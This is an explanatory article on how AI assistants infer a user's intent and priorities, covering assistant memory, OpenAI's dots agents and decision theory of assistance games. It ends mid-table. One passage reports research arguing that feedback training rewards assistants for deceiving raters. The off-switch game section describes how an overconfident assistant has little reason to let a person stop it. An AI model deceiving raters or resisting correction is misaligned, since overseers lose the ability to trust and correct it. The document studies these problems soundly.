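# How AI assistants learn a person's intent and priorities while working with them

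## What an assistant has to learn about the person it works with

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person who instructs it in ordinary language. Most assistants run on a large language model, which a company trains on a great deal of text to predict how text continues, and then trains further to follow instructions. People seldom state everything they want, so an assistant has to work out the rest from the evidence it has and revise its conclusions as the work goes on. This problem is old, but it has become more pressing because some assistants have kept information about their users between conversations since 2024, and some have started work that nobody asked for since 2025.

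### What one request leaves out

Suppose a manager gives her assistant a forty-page document and types "tidy up this report before Friday". The assistant could satisfy those words by correcting the spelling, cutting ten pages, or rewriting the summary for a different reader. But she may need the board to be able to follow the argument when it meets on Friday, the figures to stay unchanged because the finance department has approved them, and the summary to take priority over the appendices if time runs short. She typed none of this because some of it seemed obvious and she had not yet thought about the rest.

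Her *intent* is what she is trying to achieve with the request, including what she leaves unsaid. Here, she wants a document that the board can follow. Her *priorities* are how she ranks competing aims, such as speed against thoroughness and the summary against the appendices. A *preference* is a liking for one outcome or way of working over another, and it may last for years (she dislikes bullet points) or for an afternoon (she wants every change marked, just this once). An assistant could know all her style preferences and still not know what the document is for.

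*Context* is everything the assistant can use besides the current request, including earlier turns of the conversation, files, screen activity, a calendar, and stored history. In this example, a calendar entry for Friday's board meeting would resolve much of the uncertainty about what she wants. The assistant uses the request and the context to form a *user model*, a representation of what she wants. The model can be explicit, such as a saved note that reads "prefers British spelling". It can also be implicit, existing only in how the language model processes the conversation so far, so nobody can open it and check it.

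Researchers call a request like hers *underspecified* because it leaves out information the assistant needs in order to do the task as she wants. The assistant can get this information by asking a *clarifying question* before or during the task. She could answer "Who will read it?" in five seconds, but answering twenty such questions might take longer than tidying the document herself. The assistant therefore also needs a rule for when to ask and when to go ahead.

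When people instruct an assistant, they probably leave out limits most often, because few of us think to forbid something we have never seen happen. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, a list of standing instructions for OpenAI's newest assistant, describes how an assistant tidying someone's digital files might move documents the person needs regularly, or delete what look like unnecessary duplicates. The article also points out that a $100 budget for a coffee maker limits the price but does not authorise a purchase. Similarly, a request for one dinner recipe does not mean that the person wants a weekly meal plan.

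### The signals, and what each one hides

A person's instructions leave out whatever she took for granted when she wrote them. They also aren't ranked by priority. She may sincerely want the assistant both to "keep it short" and to "include all the regional results," even though it will have to compromise on one of them. Standing instructions, which a user writes once and the assistant receives in every conversation, save repetition, but they keep applying after the reason for them has gone.

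An assistant learns less from a person's choices than it might seem. If it offers three versions of the summary and the manager picks the second, it learns that she preferred that one to the other two, provided she read all three. It does not learn why, or whether she would have liked a fourth version better. Clicking a permission button is also a choice, and an assistant can easily read too much into it. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes a user of Meta's agent Muse who ticked "allow always" and still expected the agent to check with them.

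An edit is richer evidence because it shows what she would rather have in the exact place where the assistant got it wrong. If she changes "utilise" to "use" four times, she probably has a general preference. If she deletes the paragraph on staffing, it is much harder to infer what she wants in future. The paragraph may have been false, confidential or too long, and each explanation has different implications for the next document. A correction in words ("leave the tables alone, finance has signed them off") often supplies the reason that an edit lacks. Edits and verbal corrections cover only the mistakes she noticed. *Pushback* is the usual term for a user's visible correction, rejection or interruption of an assistant's work.

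Silence is the weakest signal. If the manager says nothing about the new headings, she may like them, she may not have seen them, or she may have decided they aren't worth an argument. An assistant that counts silence as approval will wrongly conclude that its user likes some things she only overlooked.

Screen activity can show what a person is working on without her describing it. On 13 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced Computer History, an optional feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac that records interaction events in apps and websites the user chooses. It doesn't capture screenshots, sound or private browsing. Such a log might show that the manager opened last year's board paper just before typing her request, which would be a useful hint. It could not show what she was looking for in the paper, and it would not include the phone call in which her director told her what the board had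 complained about.

Stored history is the signal that has changed most in recent years. *Memory* here means information about a user that a system keeps between sessions and later supplies to the model. It can reveal patterns that no single conversation contains, such as a habit of asking for shorter drafts on the second round, but it hides changes in the user's situation. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* reproduces OpenAI's example of two saved notes, one about training for a marathon and one about a sprained ankle. Both were true when the user said them, but a system that treats them as equally current will give bad advice about running.

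History also belongs to an account, which is a slightly different thing from a person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced at the end of October that phone users could stay signed in to two accounts and switch between them, with separate chats and memory in each. Someone who keeps one account for work and one for home therefore has two user models, and neither covers the whole of what she cares about. (That may be exactly what she wants.)

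### From interface agents to assistants with memory

In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and her colleagues at the MIT Media Lab built learning interface agents, small programs that watched how one person handled email or meeting requests. An agent stored each situation with the action the person took, and looked up the most similar cases when something new arrived. The user set two confidence thresholds. Above the lower one, the agent suggested an action, and above the higher one, it took the action itself. The agent began with no knowledge of its user, so it wasn't much help until it had seen enough cases.

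Eric Horvitz at Microsoft Research worked on the same choice in LookOut, a scheduling helper for the Outlook email program that he described in 1999. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to arrange a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, offered help, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment. It also learned how long its user took to read messages of different lengths, so that it could wait to offer help until the user had finished reading.

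CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, was far more ambitious. The project aimed to build a single office assistant that would learn from daily use how to handle its user's email, meetings and tasks. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, funded it from 2003, and the research institute SRI International led it. Its best-known descendant is Siri, which SRI spun off as a company and Apple bought in 2010.

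These systems could mostly represent only the wants their designers had provided for, such as filing a message or scheduling a meeting. A language model removes much of this restriction because it can take a request about almost anything, and a system built around it can store what it learns as ordinary sentences. But the early chatbots began each conversation with no memory of previous ones.

OpenAI launched the first version of ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. That version relied on strong cues from the user, such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI has since compared it to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. In April 2025, the company added a background process it calls "dreaming", which compiles memories from past chats without waiting for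 an instruction.

In September 2025, ChatGPT Pulse moved ChatGPT towards *proactive assistance*, which is help that an assistant offers or carries out without a request. In Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, hopes to help people who do not think to ask or do not know how. Axios doubted that everyone would want a chatbot that starts conversations, or one that bases its answers on past chats, and mentioned Clippy, the animated helper in Microsoft Office that many users found intrusive in the 1990s.

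OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory system again in June 2026. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own figures, which show factual recall rising from 67.9% the year before to 82.8%, and adherence to users' preferences rising from 55.3% to 71.3%. These scores deserve some caution because OpenAI was rating its own product, and the two scales may not be comparable. If they are, the lower score for adherence is to be expected, since it is easier to retrieve what a person said than to act as the person would like.

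Users can see only part of what ChatGPT has learned about them. Thurrott describes a summary page where people can review and steer what ChatGPT remembers, but according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI admits that users cannot see the whole profile.

### Dots and their rivals

OpenAI launched dots, its personal agents, at its annual developer conference on 29 September 2026. An agent here is an assistant that takes actions in other software over many steps. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Altman, the chief executive, compared dots to an engineer or a chief of staff to whom users can hand ambitious work. Each dot works on its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user leaves the conversation. At first only subscribers to expensive plans and some organisations could use dots.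 On 2 December OpenAI extended them to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

What a dot can observe depends on what the user connects to it. OpenAI says more than 4,000 apps are compatible, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. Mail and calendars seem to matter most. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's general memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and the region. In October 2026, OpenAI added Apple's iCloud mail and calendar to the apps that ChatGPT users can connect (*Release notes*, 2026). Dots also learn from feedback on their work, and they carry context from one channel to another, so a project can begin in ChatGPT and continue in the workplace chat program Slack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*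 concludes that agents of this type work best for people who grant them broad access to their data and accounts.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* claims that dots work out what matters to a user, do things the way that user likes, and look for ways to help "before you ask". In the terms above, this is a claim to infer priorities, preferences, and intent that the user has not yet expressed. Some of the examples support it better than others. In one, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another, it catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. Both services are useful, but nearly everyone wants to save money, so a dot needs to know very little about its user to guess that they would welcome them. Searching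 for apartments that match a person's "budget and preferences" is a harder test, because it depends on trade-offs that the person may never have put into words, such as whether a second bedroom is worth a longer commute.

Several layers of rules determine when a dot must check with the user. While it looks for useful work in the background, it has read-only access to connected apps, so it cannot send a message, change a file or take control of a browser. The user can set custom rules for which actions the dot may take alone, which need approval, and which it may never take. If an action could affect an account or share information, an automatic review checks it against the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. According to Tom's Guide, the user always has to do some tasks personally, such as changing a password. For payments through ChatGPT's wallet, OpenAI's *Release notes*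 (2026) specify that the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan.

Fixed checkpoints like these are in effect a substitute for knowing the user. A dot that must always ask before it pays does not have to predict whether the user wants to make the payment. Outside the checkpoints, prediction still matters. OpenAI says the December version is less likely to ask for permission the user has already given but still checks before important actions. Judging which actions are important is difficult because it depends on the user. Rescheduling a dentist's appointment is trivial for one person but a real setback for another who waited four months for it.

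Early users' accounts are favourable but weak evidence. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* connected a Gmail account, and the dot found something about the reviewer's forthcoming book that even the publisher had not known. We can't tell from one find how many irrelevant ones a typical user would get. Tom's Guide's *Stop prompting ChatGPT*, by a writer with two months' use, recommends having the dot interview its user about routines, priorities and neglected chores, one question at a time, and then write its own job description for approval. This advice is sensible because it produces an explicit user model that the person can read and correct before the dot acts on it.

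Users have a harder time correcting what a dot has already learned. Tom's Guide warns that when dots reached Plus subscribers, users could not delete a dot's memories one at a time, and that disconnecting an app stopped new access but did not erase what the dot had retained from it.

The Indian Express lists Meta's Muse, Microsoft's Autopilot and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot among the agents competing with OpenAI's. Google's Personal Intelligence lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, photos and search history if the user connects them. Apple uses "personal context" to mean the messages, events and files on a device that Siri is meant to draw on. It announced this ability in June 2024 and postponed it in March 2025.

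The evidence on how well assistants understand people comes from five kinds of work, each with its own weakness. Theoretical results are exact but apply only to people who behave as the theory assumes. Tests with *simulated users*, programs that play the person and hold hidden preferences, are easy to repeat, but they are only as realistic as the program. Controlled tests of models can isolate a fault but don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Experiments with human participants capture real reactions, usually from small groups over short periods. Logs and incident reports come from real use, but they seldom record what the user wanted, and incident reports include only the failures that somebody noticed.

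## How theory says an assistant should infer a goal and decide whether to act

Suppose the manager with the forty-page report starts editing it herself while her assistant watches, and she begins by deleting a table. She may want a shorter report, or she may want a complete one and have found a mistake in that table. The assistant has to decide how far the deletion should change its estimate of what she wants, and whether that estimate is then good enough to justify cutting the appendix as well. Both questions have exact answers, but only given assumptions about how she behaves and how much a mistake would harm her.

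### From one deletion to a belief

The standard method is Bayesian inference. The designer lists candidate goals, each written θ (theta), and gives each one a *prior*, its probability before the person has done anything. Here the goals are brevity and completeness, each with a prior of 50%. The designer also needs a behaviour model, which gives the probability that a person with goal θ would take each available action. When the person acts, the assistant multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of that action under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to one. The updated probabilities become the prior for the person's next action. Researchers call these probabilities the assistant's *belief*, without implying that it has a mind.

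Much of this literature uses the *Boltzmann choice model*, the assumption that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of each action is its right-hand side divided by the total for all available actions. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks what is best for her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call it a rationality parameter. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and her behaviour carries no information about her goal. As β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best action, or to picking evenly among the best if several tie. At values in between, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best action. "Rationality" is a slightly misleading name, because a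 low β may only mean that she is in a hurry, or that she cares about something the designer left out of the values.

Suppose deleting the table is worth 2 to the manager if she wants brevity and 0 if she wants completeness. Keeping it is worth the reverse, and β = 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, a manager who wants brevity deletes the table with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. One who wants completeness deletes it with probability 0.12. The prior is even, so after one deletion the probability that she wants brevity is also 0.88. If she deletes a second table, the odds are multiplied by 7.39 again, to about 55 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.98.

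That second step assumes the two deletions were independent. If both tables came from a survey that the finance department has withdrawn, she made one decision, and the assistant should count it once. The result is just as sensitive to β. At β = 0.5 a single deletion gives 0.73, and at β = 2 it gives 0.98. Doubling β has the same effect as a second deletion. The designer has to estimate or assume β, because her edits alone don't determine it.

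### When to act and when to ask

Now the assistant considers cutting the appendix. This gains 1 if she wants brevity and loses 9 if she wants completeness, perhaps because the board would meet on Friday without figures it had asked for. Asking her first loses 0.2 because it takes a few seconds of her attention. Assume for simplicity that she always answers correctly and the assistant follows her answer. If p is the probability that she wants brevity, cutting without asking is worth p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9, and asking first is worth p × 1 − 0.2.

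| Evidence so far | Probability of brevity | Cut the appendix | Ask first | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −4.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| One deletion | 0.88 | −0.19 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Two deletions | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0 |

After one deletion, the assistant is 88% sure of what she wants, but leaving the appendix alone is still better than cutting it. After two deletions, acting is slightly better than asking.

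Both options contain the term p × 1, so it cancels when we compare them. The assistant should therefore act rather than ask when (1 − p) × loss is below the penalty for asking, which is 0.2 here. After one deletion, (1 − p) × loss is 0.12 × 9, or about 1.07, so the assistant should ask. After two, it is about 0.16, so the assistant should act. The break-even point is p = 0.978. The size of the gain doesn't affect this choice, because a question delays the gain without giving it up. It affects only whether the question is worth asking at all, which here requires p to be above 0.2.

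Under this rule, an assistant can also ask fewer questions, without knowing the user any better, by making its mistakes less harmful. If it keeps a copy of the appendix and tells her where it is, the loss might fall from 9 to 1. One deletion would then be enough evidence to go ahead. By contrast, the fixed checkpoints on OpenAI's dots amount to treating the loss as too large for any estimate to outweigh.

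Most of this theory was in place by 1999. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz gave a utility to each of four outcomes in LookOut, according to whether the program acted and whether the user wanted it to. He then added the option of asking the user, with one utility for when the user wanted the service and another for when they did not. Plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utilities of doing nothing, asking and acting are three straight lines. They give two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the first, ask between the two, and act above the second. In the report example, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.978. Without the option of asking, there would be a single threshold at 0.9, so an assistant that can ask without bothering the user much should require a higher probability before acting on its own.

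Horvitz expected these thresholds to change with circumstances. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a rush, which lowers it. LookOut's users could specify the utilities or set the thresholds directly.

Several of his twelve principles describe the same calculation. For instance, a system should use dialog to resolve key uncertainties while weighing the downside of bothering someone needlessly. Another principle is that a system should do less when it is unsure, but do it correctly. When LookOut could not work out which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the right week. Similarly, an assistant unsure about an appendix could move it into a separate file.

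*A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes LookOut's calculation as myopic because it counts only the immediate gains and losses from each option. In the report example, suppose that after the first deletion the manager is about to decide on another table, and the assistant can watch before acting. With probability 0.79 she deletes the table, and the assistant can cut the appendix without asking. Otherwise its belief returns to 50:50 and it asks. On average, watching is worth 0.71, against 0.68 for asking now. A one-step comparison leaves out this small advantage, which disappears if the delay sets her back by more than 0.03.

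### The assistance game

Planning over many steps needs a model of the whole collaboration. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) builds one from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step action, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. In the paper's *hidden-goal* version, the person starts each episode by choosing a goal from a finite set, such as dishes to cook or folders to find. She and the assistant then take turns acting. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything she does, but not her goal. It tries to maximise the total reward from her point of view, and it may use the entire history because any earlier action might be a clue to the goal.

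Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the formulation that most later work uses under the name *assistance game*. They define it as a tuple:

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states of the world (here, versions of the report). A^H and A^R are the actions that the human and the robot (here, the assistant) can take. T gives the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of possible goals, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward when the true goal is θ. P₀ is the probability distribution over the starting state and the goal, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Both players know P₀ and receive the same reward, but only the human observes θ. A solution is a pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

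The two models differ mainly in what they assume about the person. Fern and colleagues treat her behaviour as a fixed part of the environment, which the assistant has to predict. In the 2016 game she is a player, so she can change her behaviour because the assistant is learning from it.

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why a person might act differently when a robot is learning from her. The person and the robot make paperclips and staples. She makes two items first, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But a robot that assumes she acts as if alone would infer from two staples that she cares much more about staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot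 makes 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain about 4 later. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even when these aren't the most efficient way to do the task.

They also tested the idea in simulation, with 500 randomly drawn goals in a grid that a robot had to navigate. The robot estimated the goal better from demonstrations chosen to be instructive than from efficient ones. A further test varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be (β above), and the robot did best with a middling value. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfection could not distinguish between the many goals that share the same best path. No people took part, so these results support the mathematics of teaching but don't show how users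 teach.

### Why the game rewards asking, waiting and accepting correction

A good solution will often include asking questions, even though the definition doesn't mention them. The assistant's reward depends on the true θ, so a question has value whenever the answer could change what the assistant does next, and the designer doesn't need to add a separate reward for asking them.

Waiting can help for a similar reason. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the assistant learns the true reward function only after a delay. Until then, the best policy balances expected reward against the ability to pursue a range of possible goals later. If the manager will explain on Thursday what the board needs, the assistant should spend Wednesday on edits it can reverse.

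An assistant can also protect several goals at once by planning for every goal it considers possible. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants in a puzzle with doors, keys and gems. The first minimised the expected cost over all possible goals, while the second picked one goal at random, weighted by how likely it thought each was. When the quickest route to the most likely goal would have put another likely goal out of reach, the first assistant kept both reachable. In a problem where the goal inference was wrong, the first assistant failed and the second sometimes helped by luck.

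*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models correction with a robot that is considering an action without knowing its value to the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. If the human is rational, she stops the robot exactly when the action would harm her, so waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is better whenever the robot believes the action could either benefit or harm her.

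We can check this against the appendix. After two deletions, waiting for the manager's verdict is worth 0.98 if there is no penalty for interrupting her, and acting is worth 0.82. The difference, 0.16, equals (1 − p) × loss, so the act-or-ask rule is the off-switch result with a penalty added for interrupting her.

The result depends on the manager judging well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat the analysis for a human who makes Boltzmann-style mistakes (their β runs the other way, from 0 for a perfectly rational person to infinity for one who chooses at random). At β = 1 in their formula, the manager approves a useful cut only 73% of the time, though she almost never approves a harmful one. Waiting after two deletions is then worth 0.72, which is less than acting, even if asking carries no penalty. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should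 not give the child an off switch.

In this model, an assistant defers to the user because it is uncertain about what she wants and expects her to choose well. If it is certain of her goal, it has reason to wait only if she never makes a mistake. Overconfidence is therefore more dangerous than a simple error rate would suggest, because an assistant that confidently misreads a user also has the least reason to let her stop it. Deference also depends on the assistant treating her "no" as information. If it models the off switch as a random event, like a power cut, it never gains from letting her control the switch.

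Companies have mostly trained assistants by another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate responses and the model is trained to produce the kind they rate highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this method rewards deception, because the people giving feedback can be fooled, and discourages assistants from asking questions or hedging, because it aims for highly rated single responses. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants, so an assistant gains nothing by only appearing to help.

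In the appendix example, suppose 100 raters have each deleted one table, and 88 of them want brevity. Each rater compares a response that cuts the appendix with one that asks whether to cut it. The 88 prefer the cut because it gives them what they want without a question. The cut therefore wins by a wide margin, although its average value is −0.19 and the question's is 0.68. Counting preferences shows how many raters liked a response better, but not how badly the cut served the other 12. Rating whole conversations, or asking raters how much worse one outcome was, would remove part of this problem, so the criticism applies most strongly to the simple form of the method.

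### Two standing objections

Assistance games are very hard to solve. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete even when the world is perfectly predictable. Nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that their game, which treats the human as a player, reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. The assistant can then track its current belief about θ instead of the full history. This makes the problem exponentially less complex than general cooperative games with private information, but it is still hard. The reduction also assumes that the human and robot could agree on a joint strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider clearly infeasible in reality.

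The problem gets harder as the assistant has to keep track of more. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models a person with fallible memory and an assistant that must choose which past observation to remind her of. The assistant's belief has to cover everything she may or may not remember, and standard planning and learning methods often work poorly with beliefs that large.

Worst cases can exaggerate the difficulty, though. The hard cases in the proof by Fern and colleagues, which they call pathological, are ones in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late. They also studied an easier setting, where the person is competent alone, always accepts useful help, and is never harmed by useless help. There, a simple policy that looks only one step ahead falls short of an all-knowing assistant by no more than the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures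 the initial uncertainty. For a thousand equally likely goals, that limit is about ten missed chances to help. Roughly, this is because whenever the likeliest guess is wrong, what the person does instead rules out at least half of the remaining probability. But this setting excludes harmful mistakes such as cutting the wrong appendix, and the decision to ask matters most in cases like that.

Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained an assistant for a Minecraft building game with more than 10^400 possible goals, so the computational objection now seems less decisive.

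The other objection, which better computing doesn't remove, is that the assistant needs an accurate model of the person. Fern and colleagues accept that their approach is useful only if this model is reasonably accurate, and suggest initially assuming that the person is close to rational and learning from there. Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier work often used simulated humans whose planning or learning can differ considerably from that of real people. Gori and colleagues raise the same objection to Horvitz's scheme, which requires knowing how much each intervention burdens the user.

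If the assistant's model of a person is wrong, it can misjudge how likely a goal is and make a bad decision, and more computing power would only let it reach that decision faster. Suppose the assistant assumes β = 2 but the manager's β is really 1. After one deletion, it computes a probability of 0.98 and cuts the appendix, when the true probability is 0.88 and it should have asked.

### One round of teaching

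In July 2026 two groups published proofs that avoid the computational difficulty under stated conditions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac looked for games in which a single action by the person can show conclusively what she wants.

They begin with a case where ordinary inference fails. A human and a robot take turns stacking blocks, and two are in place. The human wants one of two shapes. The *side shape* needs two more blocks at the side. The *mixed shape* needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes she acts as if alone, and it sees her put a block at the side. This move fits both shapes but is somewhat better evidence for the side shape. However rational the robot takes her to be, its probability for the side shape can rise from a starting value b to at most 2b / (1 + b), for example from 0.2 to 0.33. The robot therefore puts the last block on top and completes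 the mixed shape. If she starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side and again completes the mixed shape, so neither first move gets her the side shape if that is what she wants.

When an edit to a report serves several goals, an assistant can't tell from that edit alone which goal the person has. For example, if a manager deletes a duplicated table, that isn't evidence that they want a shorter report, because someone who wants a complete report would delete it too.

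The person and the robot can resolve this by reasoning about each other. A person who wants the mixed shape does slightly better to start on top, because a robot that reads her literally then knows what she is building. This leaves a block at the side free to signal the side shape. The paper calls her behaviour *pedagogic* and a robot that expects it *pragmatic*. The pragmatic robot reads a side block as a deliberate signal and becomes certain that she wants the side shape. The paper proves that for a class of games called *action-separable*, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game, and the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

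The result holds under demanding conditions. Each goal must have best signalling actions that it shares with no other goal, and the person must be able to signal without losing any progress on the task. Both players must know the prior. The result also assumes the limit where both are perfectly rational, and the paper's own analysis gives some reason for caution about this. When the robot starts out fairly convinced of the wrong shape, the advantage of placing the best block over another shrinks exponentially as the robot's choices become more decisive, so the person would have to be ever more precisely rational to act on it. The results were checked by calculation in the block example, without human participants.

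Some earlier researchers doubted that pragmatic robots are useful, because these robots depend on the human meaning to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what a person does, whether or not its model of her is right, and so gives her more control. This seems plausible when the person notices the robot's reaction and tries something else. But if a manager deletes a table absent-mindedly, a more responsive assistant treats the deletion as a deliberate signal.

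### Learning over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a human and an assistant can do if they start without a shared code and learn from repeated interaction. In each of T rounds, the human observes her current preference, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The measure of success is *regret*, the gap between the reward the pair earned and a benchmark.

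Finding the best pair of policies by brute force is infeasible, since ten possible preferences and ten actions on each side already give 10^20 pairs. The paper makes the problem tractable by showing that it has diminishing returns, meaning that each further option the assistant makes available adds less than the one before. Efficient algorithms for problems with this structure guarantee only a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable reward. The benchmark is therefore 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

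Against this benchmark, total regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the human and assistant agree beforehand on a code that lets the human communicate a new policy through a sequence of actions, the rate improves to √T, the best possible. In both cases, the human's algorithm seldom changes its strategy, while the assistant's adapts quickly. This makes intuitive sense, because two partners who both keep changing will have trouble learning from each other.

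These rates describe the very long run. The T^(3/4) bound also contains factors that depend on the number of actions, and with ten actions on each side they multiply it by 100. Even ignoring logarithms and hidden constants, the bound then guarantees nothing until the pair has played about a hundred million rounds. Real performance could be far better than this worst-case bound, and the authors think its dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

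The assumptions limit the result more than the rates do. First, the sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins, so the theorem doesn't cover a manager who comes to like short reports because her assistant keeps producing them. The paper shows that learning runs into fundamental limits when preferences can react to earlier rounds. Second, the human must follow an algorithm that tracks every past preference and works out a joint strategy for both sides. Third, the assistant must see its reward after each round, but an assistant editing a report gets at best a correction or an edit, and otherwise silence.

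## Why behaviour can mislead an assistant about what a person wants

Suppose the manager deletes two tables. Perhaps she wants a short report, or perhaps she wants a complete one but always cuts too much on her first pass and puts it back the day before the deadline. Both explanations fit the deletions, but the assistant should cut the appendix only if the first is true. The Bayesian calculation could give one goal a higher probability than the other only because the designer had already decided, by choosing a behaviour model and a value for β, how her goals lead to her actions.

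### One record of edits, many explanations

Inferring what a person wants from her behaviour is an *identification problem*, because several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function R scores what she does by how much she wants it. The *planner* p, which includes all her biases and bad habits, turns R into behaviour. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation, and a pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π.

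Even perfect knowledge of a person's policy π (how they would act in every situation), which is far more than any assistant will have, does not by itself rule out any reward function. A planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and there is always one that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Every reward function therefore fits the person's behaviour when paired with that planner.

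Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a manager who wants brevity deletes a table with probability 0.88. A manager with β = −1 tends to pick the worse option, so one who wants completeness also deletes a table with probability 0.88. An assistant could not tell the two apart even after a thousand reports.

Choosing the simpler explanation does not rule out the second manager, even though most of us would reject that manager as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra symbols, so the mirror-image pair is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest pairs are also useless. In one, the person wants nothing and acts out a fixed routine. In another, she wants exactly what she does at every moment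 and never makes a mistake. These pairs need little more than a description of her behaviour, and no pair that fits her behaviour can be much shorter than that.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. For example, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. Their formal results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language that makes the right answer the shortest. But the designer would need to know the right answer first, and the mirror-image problem remains even if the conjecture is false.

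A *normative assumption* does help. This is an assumption about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone cannot supply. People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they share such assumptions. In the report example, assuming that people seldom work against their own goals rules out a β of −1. Assuming that people are usually truthful about their reasons lets the assistant learn from "I'll put the tables back on Thursday". Without that assumption, her remark is only more behaviour to explain. Language models may learn many such assumptions from human writing, which contains many comments on why people do things, but someone still has to decide that those comments are roughly true.

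Knowing how a person reached a decision can also help an assistant infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and decides to call, either because she wants his money or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. If she judged her chances from the cards, she expected to win and wants the money. But if she relied on Bob's confident play, she called expecting to lose, so she wants to flatter him. An assistant that knew what the manager had read just before she deleted a table would have a similar but weaker clue.

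### What a wrong β does

An assumption strong enough to identify a goal can also be false. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between how the assistant assumes people behave and how they actually behave. Suppose the manager made her two deletions on a crowded train, and her true β was 0.25, but the assistant assumes it was 1.

| After two deletions | Assistant's figures (β = 1) | Correct figures (β = 0.25) |
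|---|---|---|
| Probability of brevity | 0.98 | 0.73 |
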